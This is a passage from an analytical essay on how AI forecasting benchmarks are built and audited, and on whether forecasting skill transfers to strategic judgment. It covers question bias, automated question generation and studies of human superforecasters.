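ForecastBench is designed to cover longer horizons than FutureEval. Each data question calls for up to eight forecasts, from 7 days to ten years ahead, but the three-year forecasts from July 2024 won't come due until July 2027, and the ten-year ones not until 2034. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) points out that the questions resolved so far lean toward the shortest horizons and the data series. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work and so has an interest in making this criticism, but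 the due dates support its point about horizons.

FutureEval has a better mix of question types than ForecastBench. In its spring season, 31% of questions required a numerical answer and 13% were multiple choice, while ForecastBench has so far used only yes-or-no questions. Metaculus also gave less weight to some questions whose answers were likely to move together, which reduces the effect of having many questions about one election. An AI that did well on both benchmarks would have shown some skill across different kinds of questions, but it would still have no scored forecasts about anything more than a year or so away.

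### The tilt toward the status quo

Most things that people ask about don't happen by the deadline. Tetlock said the share of questions in his tournament that resolved in favor of the status quo varied from year to year, and had been about 70% in the latest year. In FutureEval's spring season, 67% of the yes-or-no questions resolved no, compared with about 70% in Metaculus's main feed.

These statistics aren't quite the same. For example, "Will the prime minister still be in office in June?" resolves yes if nothing changes. But because writers usually phrase a question so that yes means something new has happened, the two probably overlap a great deal.

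Short deadlines explain part of the tilt toward "no" answers. If a government has a 2% chance of falling in any given month, it has about a 6% chance of falling within three months and about a 91% chance of falling within ten years. A contest with a three-month limit will record mostly correct noes about such governments, but someone planning for the next decade should expect nearly all of them to fall.

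A skewed set of questions can also hide a bad habit. If 30% of proposed changes happen, a forecaster who gives every change a 20% chance, without looking at the details, gets a Brier score of 0.22, hardly worse than the 0.21 for always saying 30%. If half of them happen, the same forecaster scores 0.34, much worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. Metaculus instructs its own AI forecasters to remember that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo. That is good advice for questions that close in a few weeks, but an AI that applied it to a question about 2040 might do badly.

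ForecastBench has a related bias toward nearly settled questions. Dominus found that half of its market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100%. IARPA's question writers had screened out events that looked this certain. If the prices are well calibrated, anyone who copies them can expect a Brier score below 0.05 on those questions.

### Three ways a question can fail

A question on the right subject can still be badly written. Rethink Priorities sorts these writing faults into three kinds.

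A question is ambiguous when it is unclear what would count as an answer. The bet on restaurants selling cultured meat was ambiguous and needed an arbiter. One candidate was a test kitchen that at first gave its food away, which arguably did not count as selling it. The arbiter was still unsure of the verdict after issuing it.

A misaligned question is clear but doesn't measure what the person asking cares about. The betting site TradeSports offered a contract on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. The contract's rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense. North Korea launched the missile, but the department considered the details secret and declined to confirm them, so the contract resolved no.

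A question may be clear and well aimed but uncompelling, meaning that too few people care enough to work on it. In 2021 Kalshi offered weekly markets on COVID-19 cases and vaccinations, much as experts had recommended. According to Schwarz, they attracted an average of only $8,000 each. One was on whether Germany's cases would exceed 35,000 in the last week of December. It was trading at 3% a week before the Omicron variant hit, and it resolved yes.

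Fixing the first fault can cause the second. A writer who removes ambiguity by naming a source and spelling out exactly what counts also takes away the referee's freedom to follow the spirit of the question. If TradeSports had asked only whether there would be a launch and let a sensible referee decide, the contract would have resolved yes. But when a referee has that freedom, forecasters must predict the referee's decision as well as the event, and a dishonest referee can bet on the outcome.

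Revising a question's wording to match its intent doesn't always help. *Best practices for question writing*, a guide to common failures, adapts a question from Tetlock's project about whether any incident in the South China Sea would kill someone by 2018. The writer presumably had a clash between navies in mind, but the answer would also have been yes if a warship had accidentally run over a fishing boat and killed someone. Excluding accidents would rule out that case, but the two governments involved would then disagree about whether a collision was an accident.

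The same guide warns about questions whose answers depend on something uninteresting. For example, the answer to a question about how quickly the best AI of 2020 could learn the video game Dota 2 depended mostly on whether OpenAI, which had built the leading system, chose to build another. It depended less on progress in machine learning, which the question appears to be about.

Misalignment can cause an adviser's useful forecast to be recorded as a failure. In the TradeSports case, bettors seem to have assumed that the department would confirm a launch, so their prices gave the public a reasonable forecast of the launch itself. Those who correctly predicted that North Korea would launch still lost their bets.

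### The case for narrow questions

People who run forecasting sites know this and have good reasons to prefer narrow questions. If they annul a vague one, everybody who worked on it gets nothing and has less reason to come back. Metaculus had to annul 30 of its 327 spring questions, even with experienced writers. Paleka and colleagues note that Polymarket, where money is at stake, has repeatedly resolved markets in mistaken or controversial ways. Questions with longer horizons are harder to resolve, because the source named in the criteria may change its methods or cease to exist.

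Vague questions also let people answer the question they would rather argue about. IARPA's tournament asked whether Swiss or French investigators would find polonium in the remains of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat. According to Tetlock, some forecasters read this as asking whether Israel had killed him, took offense, and said no. The best superforecasters listed the ways polonium could have got there and gave a higher probability. The investigators did find some. A broader question about who was to blame would not have exposed the error.

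Narrow forecasts do inform decisions. Schwarz counts 196 markets on American tariffs and thinks they produced accurate information that businesses could act on. During the 2026 war with Iran, energy traders and shipping companies could follow markets that resolved daily or weekly. Schwarz canceled a trip in February 2020 after reading COVID-19 forecasts on Metaculus. Rethink Priorities points out that a stand-in question does no harm if it moves closely with the thing people care about. For example, people accept election markets that rely on news reports of the result.

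That defense works when someone has checked that the forecast is connected to the decision. It is convincing for tariffs, where the two concern nearly the same thing, and weak for a count of names on an export blacklist.

### From skewed questions to skewed scores

These audits don't prove that AI scores are too high, and Paleka and colleagues say they have no such proof. They mention ImageNet, a collection of photographs with unusually many dog breeds. Image-recognition systems trained on it still learned to pick out features that were useful for other pictures. A question bank that is half about armed conflict might be equally harmless. In the terms of the earlier formula, an audit of content gives the number of scored judgments in each class but not the error in each class, and a skewed mix distorts the average only if the errors differ.

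To test one such skew, Dominus sorted 423,396 resolved forecasts by how close the market price was to 50% and compared forecasters' errors with the market's. The average forecaster did better relative to the market when the price was near 50% than when it was near 0 or 100%, by 0.035 on the Brier scale. Superforecasters beat the market by about 0.017, and when Dominus reweighted their questions to match the mix that the AIs faced, that margin changed by only 0.0006. The difference in question mix therefore accounted for little of their lead, although the 0.035 gap was large enough that a different mix could in principle have produced all of it.

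A skew that looks alarming can make almost no difference to a particular comparison. The check was possible only because the benchmark had many questions at every price, and nobody can run it on ten-year questions that haven't resolved yet.

Reading the questions is also a poor way to judge how hard they are. Tetlock said that experts' predictions of how predictable a question will be have a correlation of perhaps 0.25 at most with what happens. Labels don't help much either. Good Judgment notes that some of ForecastBench's market questions, such as those about casualty counts or the price of a commodity on a given day, are really data questions. An auditor who counts them as tests of political judgment will overestimate how much of it the benchmark tests.

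An audit is much more reliable when it reports that something is missing, because that requires no scores. For example, FutureEval's spring season had no question that ran past May. Good Judgment also points out that no benchmark yet scores deciding what to ask, which is where an official with a general worry about chip exports would need an adviser to start.

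## Audits of questions written by AI

Language models can now do much of the work of deciding what to ask, and they can write questions by the thousand. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail a system built by FutureSearch. AI agents write questions, discard the weak ones and look up the answers months later, while people check only samples. The researchers also published the instructions for each step, so outsiders can see what the system selects for.

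### From 2,500 seeds to 1,499 questions

Each question grows from a seed, a piece of text that gives the AI something real to ask about. The team used 2,000 news articles and 500 explanations of long-range revenue forecasts, one for each company in the S&P 500 share index. The system then worked in four steps:

1. An AI agent with web access read each seed and proposed up to seven draft questions. This produced 14,073 drafts.
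2. Another agent rewrote each draft with definitions, dates and a source for the answer.
3. Three "verifiers", which are also AI agents, graded each question on its quality, its clarity and whether an AI would be able to resolve it.
4. A program removed duplicates.

Only 1,499 questions remained, about 11% of the drafts. The verifiers for quality and clarity rated each question "bad", "meh", "good" or "great", and only "great" passed. A question passed on resolvability only if the rating was "very certainly yes", meaning a better than 95% chance that an AI would find the right answer. Another agent forecast each question so that the team could remove trivial ones, with a probability below 2% or above 98%, but there were so few that the team kept them.

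The time horizon shrank as soon as the AI turned seeds into questions. The company seeds covered what revenues might be in 2030 and 2035, but every question had to resolve between 15 October and 31 December 2025, at most about three months after the AI wrote it. Bosse and colleagues don't show which questions came from which seed, but one of their published examples looks like it could have come from the Boeing seed. The question was whether, by the end of December, the US aviation regulator would lift its freeze on expanding 737 MAX production or raise the limit of 38 planes a month. Anyone forecasting Boeing's revenue in 2035 has to consider how many planes it will be able to build, but it hardly matters for that forecast whether the regulator acts before New Year.

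### What the verifiers look for

No verifier scores whether the answer would matter to a decision. The quality criteria are whether more research should change the forecast, whether the answer is uncertain, and whether two good forecasters could reasonably differ by 20 percentage points. The clarity checklist covers definitions, time zones and thresholds. The resolvability checklist covers whether the source exists and is free to read, and whether a person could settle the question within ten minutes. A question about sanctions and a question about ice hockey can both get full marks, and the final set includes a question on whether the Toronto Maple Leafs would lead their division on New Year's Eve.

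Bosse and colleagues deliberately left importance out. Their list of desirable qualities makes timely resolution a primary aim, and relevance to decisions and a variety of horizons secondary ones. They rank relevance lower because it depends on who is deciding, which is reasonable for a company that wants a general test. But they also say that they want "consequential" questions. To get them, they chose seeds that seemed likely to lead to valuable questions, then checked the results by sorting them into topics.

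The rewriting step can take a question further from the original worry. The instructions' example of good practice replaces a question about war between China and Taiwan with one about whether more than ten missiles are fired within 24 hours, because "missile" is much easier to define than "war". A naval blockade of Taiwan would be a disaster, but it wouldn't count under the new question.

The AI is also allowed to move numerical thresholds toward wherever the answer is most uncertain, and to put quality ahead of faithfulness to the draft. Suppose a shipping firm would change its routes if a tariff went above 25%, but whether the tariff will go above 15% is closer to an even bet. The system would tend to ask about 15%, because that question better separates good forecasters from bad ones, even though it is nearly useless to the firm.

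The 12,574 discarded drafts would show most directly what the system filters out. Bosse and colleagues don't describe them, so outsiders can't check whether the drafts discarded as unclear were also the more important ones.

### The questions that survived

The set's topics look serious. Regulatory and policy actions make up 22.5% of the questions, US government 12.6%, economics and markets 11.7%, international security 11.2% and court cases 10%. The war in Gaza makes up another 8.1% and Iran's nuclear program 4.1%, shares that reflect the news that fortnight. An official would find far more of interest in this set than in ForecastBench's 2024 question bank, which was heavy on conflict.

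However, sorting by topic is a weak test of importance. Two of the questions on the COP30 climate summit count equally as climate negotiations. One is whether a main decision would contain the exact phrase "phase-out of fossil fuels", which diplomats fight over, and the other is whether the closing session would start on or after Sunday 23 November. The international security group includes a question similar to the Entity List one, on whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to a sanctions list. As with chip controls, the count would be little evidence of whether the sanctions were working.

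The team's own checks were mostly about whether the questions were sound:

| Check | Result | Metaculus, for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Share resolving yes | 29.1% | about 30% |
| Share that should be annulled (estimate) | 3.9% | about 8% |
| Errors by the AI resolver (estimate) | 4.9% | not given |
| Share that outside experts accepted | 75.2% | not given |

The second and third rows come from an expert who carefully resolved 100 questions chosen at random. Three should have been annulled, and the AI resolver had made four mistakes. The statistical method puts the published estimates slightly above 3% and 4%. The plausible range for annulments is 1.1% to 8.4%, so the AI's questions may need annulling at least as often as those on Metaculus.

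The resolver was three copies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 as a tiebreaker. Gemini tended to accept search snippets without checking them, and on its own it would not have annulled any questions. It also got the Venezuela question wrong. A lack of news about new sanctions didn't prove that there had been none, and checking properly required searching a government database.

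The outside experts, who were professional forecasters, were stricter than the AI verifiers. They accepted 75.2% of the 149 questions they rated, called 16.8% trivial or uninteresting, and rejected 8.1% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. (The paper gives the number accepted as 122, but the percentages and total imply 112.) So about a quarter of the questions fell short, even though a question had to be rated "great" for both quality and clarity to pass.

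### Why stronger models score better

As a further check, Bosse and colleagues had five models forecast the whole set.

| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.134 |
| GPT-5 | 0.149 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.155 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.165 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.179 |
| Saying 29% every time | 0.207 |

The last row is the score for knowing only the base rate. All five models beat it, and among each company's models, the larger or newer one did better. Gemini 3 Pro's score on 500 of the questions also improved, from 0.141 to 0.132, when each question was broken into smaller ones and those were researched, although some of the improvement may have come from doing the extra research two days later.

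These results rule out some serious faults. If the answers were close to coin tosses, or if the resolver had got many of them wrong, the stronger models would not have scored higher so consistently. In the earlier formula for transfer, the results suggest that the scores are reliable, but they are not evidence about the latent correlation between skill on these questions and skill on strategic ones. Stronger models are better at most things, so a test of only ice hockey questions might well have ranked the five in the same order. Testing transfer would require scores on strategic questions to compare with these, and every question here closed by the end of December.

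Some of the skill that the set rewards may even make longer-range forecasts worse. Bosse and colleagues noticed many questions asking whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within three months. The answer was almost always no, because large institutions are slow. The models didn't fully account for this. Their average forecasts were between 37% and 42%, but only 29% of the events happened. An AI that learned to distrust announcements would do better on this set, but it could easily do worse at forecasting what those institutions will have done by 2035.

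### Questions written backward from the news

FutureSearch had to wait for its answers. A quicker method is to write a question from an article about something that has already happened, so that the answer is available at once. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) includes instructions telling an AI to ask about something the article explicitly states, but to phrase the question as though the event were still to come. A developer can then test any model whose training data ends before the article appeared.

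But only things that happened and made the news can become questions. Paleka and colleagues examined Daily Oracle, a large question set that Hui Dai, Ryan Teehan and Mengye Ren built this way. One question asks whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024. A sensible forecaster would give this a tiny probability, but the answer is yes, because the question exists only because someone found the body. Paleka and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of the set is too specific in this way, though they admit the judgment is subjective.

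Other questions are missing because journalists rarely report the answers. They report that schools in Nevada are closing this week, but not that schools in Washington are staying open. Similarly, if a company shuts down early in the year, its third-quarter revenue is zero. Asking about that revenue would have been fair the year before, but the question is unlikely to appear because few people write articles about a company that no longer exists.

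To test how much a question's wording reveals the answer, Paleka and colleagues trained a small 2021 language model on part of the set and tested it on later questions. The model had no access to news or search, so it could only pick up patterns in the phrasing. They balanced the yes and no answers so that always answering yes would score 50%. The model got more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions right, and up to 80% of the questions with four options, where guessing gets 25%. On questions from Metaculus and Manifold, it scored only 55% and 59%. When the team rebuilt the Daily Oracle method with a newer AI and better instructions, the small model still got 55% of the four-option questions right.

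A partial fix is to pair each question with a slightly altered copy that has the opposite answer. The Detroit question, for example, could be paired with a copy about a different street. An AI can then no longer do well just by saying yes to anything oddly specific. But the copy is as strange as the original, and telling the two apart isn't a skill anyone needs from an adviser. The fix also doesn't bring back the questions that the news left out.

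FutureSearch's questions avoid the worst of this because the AI wrote them before anyone knew the answers, but they still depend on the news for their subjects. A slow change that no journalist covered during those two weeks could enter the set only through one of the company seeds.

### Generators that aim at importance

Some newer systems do try to select for importance. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) set out to test AI on "events that matter". Their 287 questions are posed as if on 1 July 2026, although the system wrote them later. To limit hindsight, it picks events from calendars and news published before that date. For regular statistics, a fixed rule sets the threshold from earlier figures. One question asks whether Britain's economic growth in the second quarter would exceed the 0.6% first reported for the first quarter. The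 team acknowledges that the system still wrote some questions with the outcomes visible.

Wang and colleagues judge importance by public attention, keeping events that many people follow, such as central bank decisions and the earnings of large companies. Attention is easy to measure and a reasonable proxy for importance, but it misses matters that are important and dull. A system that selected questions by attention might have skipped Kalshi's little-traded COVID-19 markets.

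*CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) uses a more demanding measure. It gives an AI a large question that already has a busy market on Polymarket. The AI has to propose a smaller question that will resolve within a given 30-day window and should change people's minds about the large one. A second AI finds the date the smaller question resolved. The score depends on how far the large question's market price moved between the day before that date and the day after.

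The score is in bits, a unit of information. If *p* is the price before and *p′* the price after, it is:

*p′* × log₂(*p′* ÷ *p*) + (1 − *p′*) × log₂((1 − *p′*) ÷ (1 − *p*))

A price that doesn't move scores zero. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of eight models, averaged 0.016 bits over 293 large questions, equivalent to moving a price from 50% to about 57%. Picking a random moment in the window scored 0.007 (50% to 55%), and picking the best moment with hindsight scored 0.129 (50% to about 71%). Only three of the eight models did significantly better than random timing.

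The models were much better at writing resolvable questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo, by far the oldest model in the test, wrote them 94% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-5.4, but its questions scored 0.009 bits, barely above random timing. A system that filters only for clarity and resolvability, as FutureSearch's mostly does, would therefore have let through nearly all of these questions even though they were hardly informative.

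Small differences in wording also had a large effect on scores. One of the large questions was whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre would be returned by the end of the year. Claude asked whether French police would identify or arrest a suspect. DeepSeek's model asked whether a suspect would be arrested and charged. The police arrested two people on 25 October, the market moved, and Claude's question scored 0.135 bits. The charges came four days later, after traders had reacted to the arrests, so DeepSeek's question scored 0.002 bits.

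*CruxBench* comes closest so far to scoring an AI on whether it asks important questions. One weakness is that the large question's market price may have moved for reasons unrelated to the smaller question the AI asked. Another is that nobody can observe how the price would have moved if the smaller question had resolved the other way, so Dai and colleagues can't value questions one at a time and report only averages. The method also needs a large question with a busy market, which "Were the chip controls worth their cost?" will never have. The test therefore measures how well an AI finds a smaller question that helps answer a large one somebody else has already made resolvable.

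Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, give another reason to doubt that an AI can pick the questions that matter. For 59 college basketball games and 15 Metaculus questions, they asked models to name in advance the factual issues on which a forecast would depend. They then ran each forecast many times and looked for the issues on which the runs disagreed. The issues named in advance matched those disagreements less often than a random shuffle would have.

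When asked whether Frontier Airlines would go bankrupt, the model predicted that one of the issues would be whether the company would keep enough cash. If every run reaches the same conclusion about cash, that issue can't explain why the forecasts differ, but a disagreement over how much weight to give a rival airline's recent bankruptcy could. The forecasts came mostly from small, cheap models, and on the Metaculus questions the model predicting the issues didn't have the search results used in the forecasts. Stronger models may do better. Still, an official who asks an AI adviser which questions to track would be relying on the ability to predict which issues will make forecasts differ, which these models lacked.

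None of these systems extends the forecasting horizon. Wang and colleagues' questions all had to resolve between July and October, when the paper appeared. Most of the 345 questions in *WorldReasoner* (2026), which come from news articles and Polymarket, resolved between December 2025 and February 2026. *CruxBench* allows 30 days for a question to resolve, and EvoForesight, another recent system, allows one day.

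### When an AI writes its own test

*Evolving with Open Worlds* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes EvoForesight, which also writes some of the questions it is tested on. One part of the program writes questions from the day's news, a second forecasts the answers, and a third uses the results to improve both. On the program's own questions, the forecaster took the top three places among 23 combinations of system and model. That would be weak evidence by itself, but the forecaster also came first for three weeks running on FutureX, an independent test with questions about the coming week.

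The third part can steer the question generator toward whatever the forecaster is bad at. With steering on, the forecaster's accuracy fell from 60% to 53%. The team turns steering off for evaluations because it would make the test unfair. It is useful in training, but it makes questions harder without making them more important. For a women's weightlifting final, the generator produced a question about who would win the gold medal without steering, and one about how many kilograms the winner would lift in total with it.

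Outside forecasting, *Silencer* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how much an AI gains by writing its own test. Seven models wrote tests in mathematics and language understanding. A model's score relative to the group's average was about 10% higher on its own mathematics test than on one written by people, and about 6% higher in language understanding. The largest cause was wrong answer keys. A model that makes a mistake when writing the key tends to make the same mistake when taking the test, and so gets credit for it. Familiar subject matter and phrasing contributed less.

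*When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) found a similar bias in translation from languages with little written material, such as Bemba and Aymara. Each of the three models in the study ranked itself first when it both wrote the texts and graded the translations. The bias was smaller when an independent program did the grading.

Forecasting should suffer less from the largest of these problems because events determine the correct answers, but the problem returns if a model that makes the forecasts also looks up the answers. At FutureSearch, Gemini 3 Pro did most of the resolving and was also the top forecaster. This probably didn't decide the ranking, since the expert's check found only two wrong yes-or-no answers in 100. If Gemini had given the wrong answer an 80% chance on such questions and GPT-5 had given it 50%, the errors would have improved Gemini's average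 score relative to GPT-5's by about 0.004. Gemini's actual lead was 0.015.

Blind spots that the writer and the forecaster share are harder to detect. If both models overlook the possibility that a certain bank might fail, no question gets written about it, and the forecaster loses no points for missing it. Filters for triviality can make this worse. A system that discards every question to which an AI gives less than a 2% chance also discards the cases where the AI is confidently wrong, which a client most needs to know about. FutureSearch dropped that filter only because it caught so few questions, and its quality verifier still marks down questions whose answers look nearly certain to an AI. Chen and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in their own system, which learns from plain mistakes but can't detect overconfidence.

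No published study seems to have measured how much an AI forecaster gains on questions written by itself or by another model from the same company. A simple experiment would have models from several companies each write a set of questions and then forecast all the sets, with people resolving the questions. The bias would be the size of any unusual advantage the models had on their own sets. The experiment wouldn't reveal blind spots that all the models share unless people also wrote some of the questions. Until someone runs it, a buyer can ask who wrote the questions behind a seller's score, and prefer a set from several unrelated models. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, combining generators and having them correct one another's work nearly eliminated the bias.

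Automation makes it practical to use thousands of questions and to replace them before the answers leak into training data. Resolving one of FutureSearch's questions by hand took 13 minutes on average, even with AI assistance, so resolving the full set that way would have taken about 325 hours.

The buyer can also choose the subject. A seed can be any text, so an official could use a department's own memos on chip exports, or an AI adviser's report, one paragraph at a time. The adviser would then have to forecast questions it hadn't picked on a subject the official cares about. A company considering a new factory could do the same with its own plans, including the dull parts that no betting site would cover.

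The instructions set the deadline, so an AI could write 1,500 questions about 2035 as easily as it wrote 1,500 about December, though fewer would pass a verifier that requires near certainty that the source will still exist. Developers have little reason to ask for such long-range questions. Chen and colleagues point out that even questions that take months to settle make each round of improvement slow and costly.

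## Experiments on whether forecasting skill carries over to other tasks

Few forecasts on long-range and vague questions have been scored, so most of the evidence about transfer comes from experiments on people. It makes sense to start with how well skill lasts on the same kind of question, since it is unlikely to carry over to new kinds any better.

### More questions of the same kind

*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) studied 743 members of the Good Judgment Project, Tetlock's team in the IARPA tournament. After the first 25 questions closed, the researchers picked out the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters, who had each answered only about 15 questions by then. Over the next 174 questions, the two groups stayed more than half a standard deviation apart, a gap that would have vanished if the early scores had been luck.

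Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, cites two more figures from Tetlock's book *Superforecasting*. Accuracy in one year correlated with accuracy in the next at 0.65, and about 70% of superforecasters, the top 2%, kept their status.

The 70% figure is higher than a correlation of 0.65 would suggest. If accuracy followed a bell curve in both years, with that correlation between them, only about a quarter of one year's top 2% would be in the top 2% again. The 70% probably reflects both lasting talent and the project's decision to move its superforecasters into elite teams, where they became more accurate. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that, as a group, they didn't fall back toward the average in either of two years.

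Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) report less favorable results in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*. When they split each person's questions into two random halves, scores on the halves had a correlation of 0.74. But ranks on the project's leaderboards had correlations of only 0.37 and 0.44 from one season to the next. Random halves cover the same period, so comparing them can't show whether someone later got busy or lost interest.

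Someone choosing an adviser cares how well that adviser will do next season. With a correlation of 0.44 between seasons, a forecaster who finishes 2 standard deviations above average this season can expect to finish about 0.9 standard deviations above average next season on the same kind of question.

Forecasting skill seems to carry over between subjects better than one might expect. Mellers and colleagues sorted the 2015 study's questions by region, answer format and how long they stayed open. People who did well on one kind of question tended to do well on the others, and a single underlying factor explained much of the variation. Atanasov and Himmelstein also cite Tetlock's older study of political experts, in which experts' calibration inside their specialty correlated at 0.39 with their calibration outside it. The correlation for discrimination was 0.31.

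However, all the questions in the 2015 study were short-range. They stayed open for 109 days on average and 418 at most, so even the "long" ones were short compared with the time frames involved in planning a chip factory.

### What else predicts accuracy

A track record looks more useful when compared with the other things a client might rely on. Atanasov and Himmelstein compared several predictors of accuracy using data on 515 forecasters who worked alone. When a predictor came from the forecasts themselves, they measured it on half of a person's questions and accuracy on the other half. A higher number in the table means a closer link with accuracy.

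| Predictor | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on the other half of the questions | 0.74 |
| First forecasts close to the crowd's | 0.52 |
| Changing forecasts in small steps | 0.45 |
| Changing forecasts often | 0.32 |
| Tests of reasoning ability | 0.27 |
| Test of political knowledge | 0.10 |
| Having an advanced degree | about 0 |
| Rating oneself an expert | 0.00 |

The last two rows are close to what clients usually rely on when they hire a consultant. Most of these forecasters were well educated, which makes any benefit from a degree harder to detect, but that doesn't explain why self-rated expertise was useless.

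In a later IARPA tournament, tests of intelligence and thinking style helped identify good forecasters before any questions had resolved. After about 20 questions, people's past accuracy and activity were better predictors.

Researchers can measure how close a forecaster is to the crowd without waiting for the answer. Atanasov and Himmelstein expect this measure to be the most useful guide in tournaments with very long-range questions, where accuracy scores arrive too late. They acknowledge that it is poor at finding accurate people with unusual views. An AI could score well on it just by looking up the crowd's forecast.

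One result from a 2015 study by Mellers and colleagues suggests that some forecasting skill is specific to tournaments. Scores on a pattern-recognition test had a correlation of 0.22 with forecasting accuracy on the first 50 questions but only 0.10 on the last 50. The researchers had predicted that the correlation would fall if practice makes up for differences in intelligence. In that case, a long record partly measures practice at tournament questions, and that practice may not help much with a question like whether chip controls are worthwhile.

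### Superforecasters without outcomes to predict

Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *How generalizable is good judgment?*, came closest to testing whether proven forecasters also judge better when there is no outcome to check. They distinguished four standards:

- **Correspondence** means that judgments match what happens. A Brier score measures this.
- **Coherence** means that judgments obey logic and the laws of probability.
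- **Consistency** means giving similar judgments about similar cases.
- **Discrimination** here means giving different judgments about different cases. Unlike the discrimination that contributes to a Brier score, it can be measured without knowing what happened.

Superforecasters had already excelled at correspondence. To test the other three, the researchers ran two online surveys six months apart. The first had 173 superforecasters, 75 regular forecasters from the same tournament and 92 undergraduates. The second had 67 superforecasters, 90 regular forecasters and 186 undergraduates. Some of the forecasters took both surveys.

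Both surveys asked people to imagine an intelligence report that described an event, such as China seizing a disputed shoal, with a phrase like "likely" or "almost impossible". People gave the probability they thought the phrase meant, and the lowest and highest probabilities it could plausibly mean.

A consistent reader should take "likely" to mean roughly the same thing whatever the event, and the three groups tied on this measure. The researchers also counted a narrower plausible range as a sign of consistency, and superforecasters did better on this in five of ten comparisons in the first survey and all ten in the second. But a narrow range shows precision rather than consistency, because someone could give "likely" a narrow range for every event and still change its meaning from one event to the next.

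To measure discrimination, the researchers looked mainly at how far apart people placed "almost impossible" and "almost certain". Superforecasters placed them furthest apart, and also spread the five phrases as a whole most widely. Mellers and colleagues think it reasonable to expect a better judge to separate the extreme phrases more, but they see little reason to expect the same with milder ones such as "doubtful" and "possible". Superforecasters had also spent years turning their beliefs into numbers, which may explain part of the difference.

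The coherence tasks were puzzles with correct answers. In one, a commander has intercepted a message in a certain cipher and must work out which of two enemy teams sent it, but can look up only two facts. The useful facts are how often each team uses that cipher, but many people ask for two facts about the same team. Two medical puzzles examined whether people would choose the more informative test, and whether they would order a scan that couldn't change the treatment.

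The second survey had five problems that require Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence. In one of them, 1% of women screened have breast cancer. The test detects 80% of cancers but also gives a positive result for 9.6% of women without cancer. The task is to find the probability that a woman with a positive result has cancer. Of 1,000 women, about 8 will have cancer and test positive, and about 95 will test positive without having cancer, so the answer is 8 out of 103, or about 7.8%.

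| Result | Superforecasters | Regular forecasters | Undergraduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average plausible range for "possible", second survey | 38 points | 47 points | 55 points |
| Average gap between neighboring phrases, first survey | 14 points | 9 points | 6 points |
| Average gap between neighboring phrases, second survey | 18 points | 13 points | 9 points |
| Chose useful facts about the message | 41% | 36% | 32% |
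| Chose the more informative medical test | 77% | 63% | 54% |
| Declined the useless scan | 71% | 63% | 38% |
| Solved the breast cancer problem | 40% | 18% | 11% |
| Solved the easiest Bayes problem (HIV) | 78% | 49% | 44% |
| Solved the hardest Bayes problem (dice and urns) | 34% | 13% | 5% |

Superforecasters came first or tied for first on every standard. Their lead on the Bayes problems was large and clear. The differences on the message puzzle and their lead over regular forecasters on the scan could easily have been due to chance.

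Superforecasters who got a Bayes problem wrong were about as far off as other people who did. Their errors were significantly smaller in only one of ten comparisons. This suggests that more superforecasters knew Bayes' rule, but that those who didn't were no better than other people at weighing the evidence intuitively.

### One skill or several

Mellers and colleagues argue from these results that good judgment is more unified than psychologists had thought. They combined each person's results into a single score, which correlated with being a superforecaster at 0.46 in the first survey and 0.60 in the second. When they corrected for the unreliability of the combined scores, the correlations rose to 0.73 and 0.84.

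Other research also links coherence to forecasting accuracy. In a study of 75 people cited by Atanasov and Himmelstein, scores on a coherence test correlated at 0.50 with forecasting accuracy. Mellers and colleagues also cite studies in which giving more weight to coherent forecasters made a crowd's forecasts over 30% more accurate. Earlier studies had mostly found weak links between coherence and accuracy. Mellers and colleagues suggest this is because few of those studies compared people who differed greatly in skill.

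But comparing such different groups also inflates the correlations. Two-thirds of the "others" in the second survey were undergraduates, who had no degrees and were on average about 17 years younger than the forecasters. Even the regular forecasters had worked alone without training in probability, while superforecasters worked in elite teams and were more motivated. The 2015 study had assigned training and teamwork at random, and both improved accuracy. A fairer test would compare people with the same training but different forecasting records.

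The corrected figures are also estimates for a perfectly reliable test, which nobody has. The size of the correction implies that the combined scores had reliabilities of only about 0.4 and 0.5. The separate measures of coherence, consistency and discrimination correlated with one another at only 0.20 on average, which is low for aspects of a single skill.

Strategic judgment is even further from these tasks. The breast cancer problem includes every number needed to solve it, while an adviser on chip controls has to decide which facts matter and how far to trust them. Consistency and coherence don't guarantee accuracy either. An adviser who expects every export control to backfire could be consistent, obey the laws of probability, and still be wrong every time.

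The experiment still gives a modest reason to prefer an adviser with a good record, because basic reasoning errors can ruin strategic advice too. For example, an adviser who orders useless medical scans may well also commission useless studies of the chip industry.

Clients could instead judge the reasoning themselves, but people aren't especially good at that. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) compares the features of forecasters' written explanations that human raters reward with those associated with accuracy. Taken one at a time, the features that raters liked tended to be the ones associated with accuracy, with a correlation of 0.45. When all the features were analyzed together, the correlation between their weights for ratings and their weights for accuracy was only 0.06. Raters penalized extreme confidence too little and gave too much credit for length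 and a factual style, both of which would favor a long AI report with two hundred sources.

### Whether AI follows the human pattern

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, forecasting is a good proxy for general intelligence, because it requires gathering data, reasoning about causes and thinking in probabilities. If that is right, a forecasting record should be better evidence about an AI than about a person.

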